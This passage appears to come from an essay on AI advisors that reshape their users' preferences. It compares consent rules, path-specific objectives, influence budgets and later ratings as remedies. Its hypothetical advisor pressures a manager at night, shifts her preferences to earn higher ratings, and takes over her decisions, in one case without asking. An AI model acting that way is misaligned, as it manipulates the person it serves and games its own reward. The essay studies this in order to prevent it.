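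*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, describes the risk of manipulation as greatest in long-term use, because personalised influence can accumulate with repeated exposure. The design of even a single request can affect the answer. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments on requests to allow website tracking. Familiar designs that push people to accept made no apparent difference to their choices, perhaps because people had grown used to them. When the designs instead pushed people to refuse, two of the three design features substantially changed what they chose. Participants could refuse every request, yet they did not seem to feel in control.

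Consenting can also limit a person's later choices. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls this the "autonomy trap". It describes people who let companies use their data to train AI, and so authorise systems that may later restrict their options in ways they could not foresee. The trap may be worse for Mara, who could be too out of practice to judge whether to withdraw her consent.

Having people agree to the influence may not solve this problem. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) considers the argument that open manipulation is ethical if a person has made an informed, voluntary decision to undergo it, and replies that such consent is open to existing criticisms of consent under European data protection law. Still, Mara's agreement in January to particular methods of persuasion would be worth more than her agreement in April to the result.

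Later consent is worth more if something interrupts the influence. The advisor could stop mentioning delegation for a month, and a colleague could then ask Mara whether she consents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that long studies replace one-time consent forms with "dynamic consent", which lets participants revisit their decision during the study. Mara's approval could similarly lapse every three months unless she renewed it. In the example her new preference is permanent, so she would renew it every time. The interruption would probably matter more for real managers, whose preferences may fade.

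A path-specific objective would complement the consent rule by removing the advisor's incentive to work for Mara's consent. It would score the months of late-night pressure followed by takeover at 3 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 33, far below support. The consent rule would prevent accidental takeovers that the path-specific objective would not. Neither would stop an advisor's ordinary help from gradually and unintentionally making Mara want to delegate.

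### What else the remedies prevent

The strictest rules would also stop influence that people value. Carroll and colleagues note that for a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot, changing the user may be the main reason to have it. The advisor that showed Mara how it compared with her on 40 purchases has better grounds for suggesting that she delegate than the one that wore her down at night. But the remedies treat the two alike, assuming that both change her taste for making decisions:

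| Remedy | Takes over in January without asking | Wears her down, then asks | Shows her accurate figures, then asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Not rewarded | Not rewarded | Not rewarded |
| Very small influence budget | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Later ratings | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Consent to a change of role | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Developers can loosen the stricter remedies, but only by judging which influence is good. They could leave a pupil's interest in algebra out of the delicate variables if the pupil had asked for a tutor, or measure a budget against what a good human teacher would do. For Mara, they could exempt changes caused by accurate and relevant evidence. Anthropic's rules for Claude already make a similar distinction between legitimate and manipulative influence. Writing such a rule is much easier than building a reward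 that reliably detects when an advisor breaks it.

People who consider Mara's advisor intent-aligned because it gives her what she wants could accept later ratings, which count her satisfaction, and probably a rule that the advisor ask first. They would resist a budget she had not set herself. Those who emphasise respect for present wishes might also accept a path-specific objective, because it would still let the advisor act on the wish to delegate she has in July.

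Consent should satisfy anyone who says the advisor is not intent-aligned only because of the January override. Those who object that it changed Mara's preference in order to earn higher ratings need the path-specific objective, the only one of the four designed to remove the advisor's reason for changing her preference. Mitelut and colleagues might prefer later measures, provided that they tested what she could still do and not how she felt about it.

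None of the four is enough for people who think the answer depends on how the wish was formed. They could accept consent if Mara had also agreed in January to the methods of persuasion, and if somebody other than the advisor checked that it had kept to them. They would object most to a strict budget, because showing her the 40 purchases would use up as much of it as three months of late-night messages if both changed her preference by the same amount for the same length of time.
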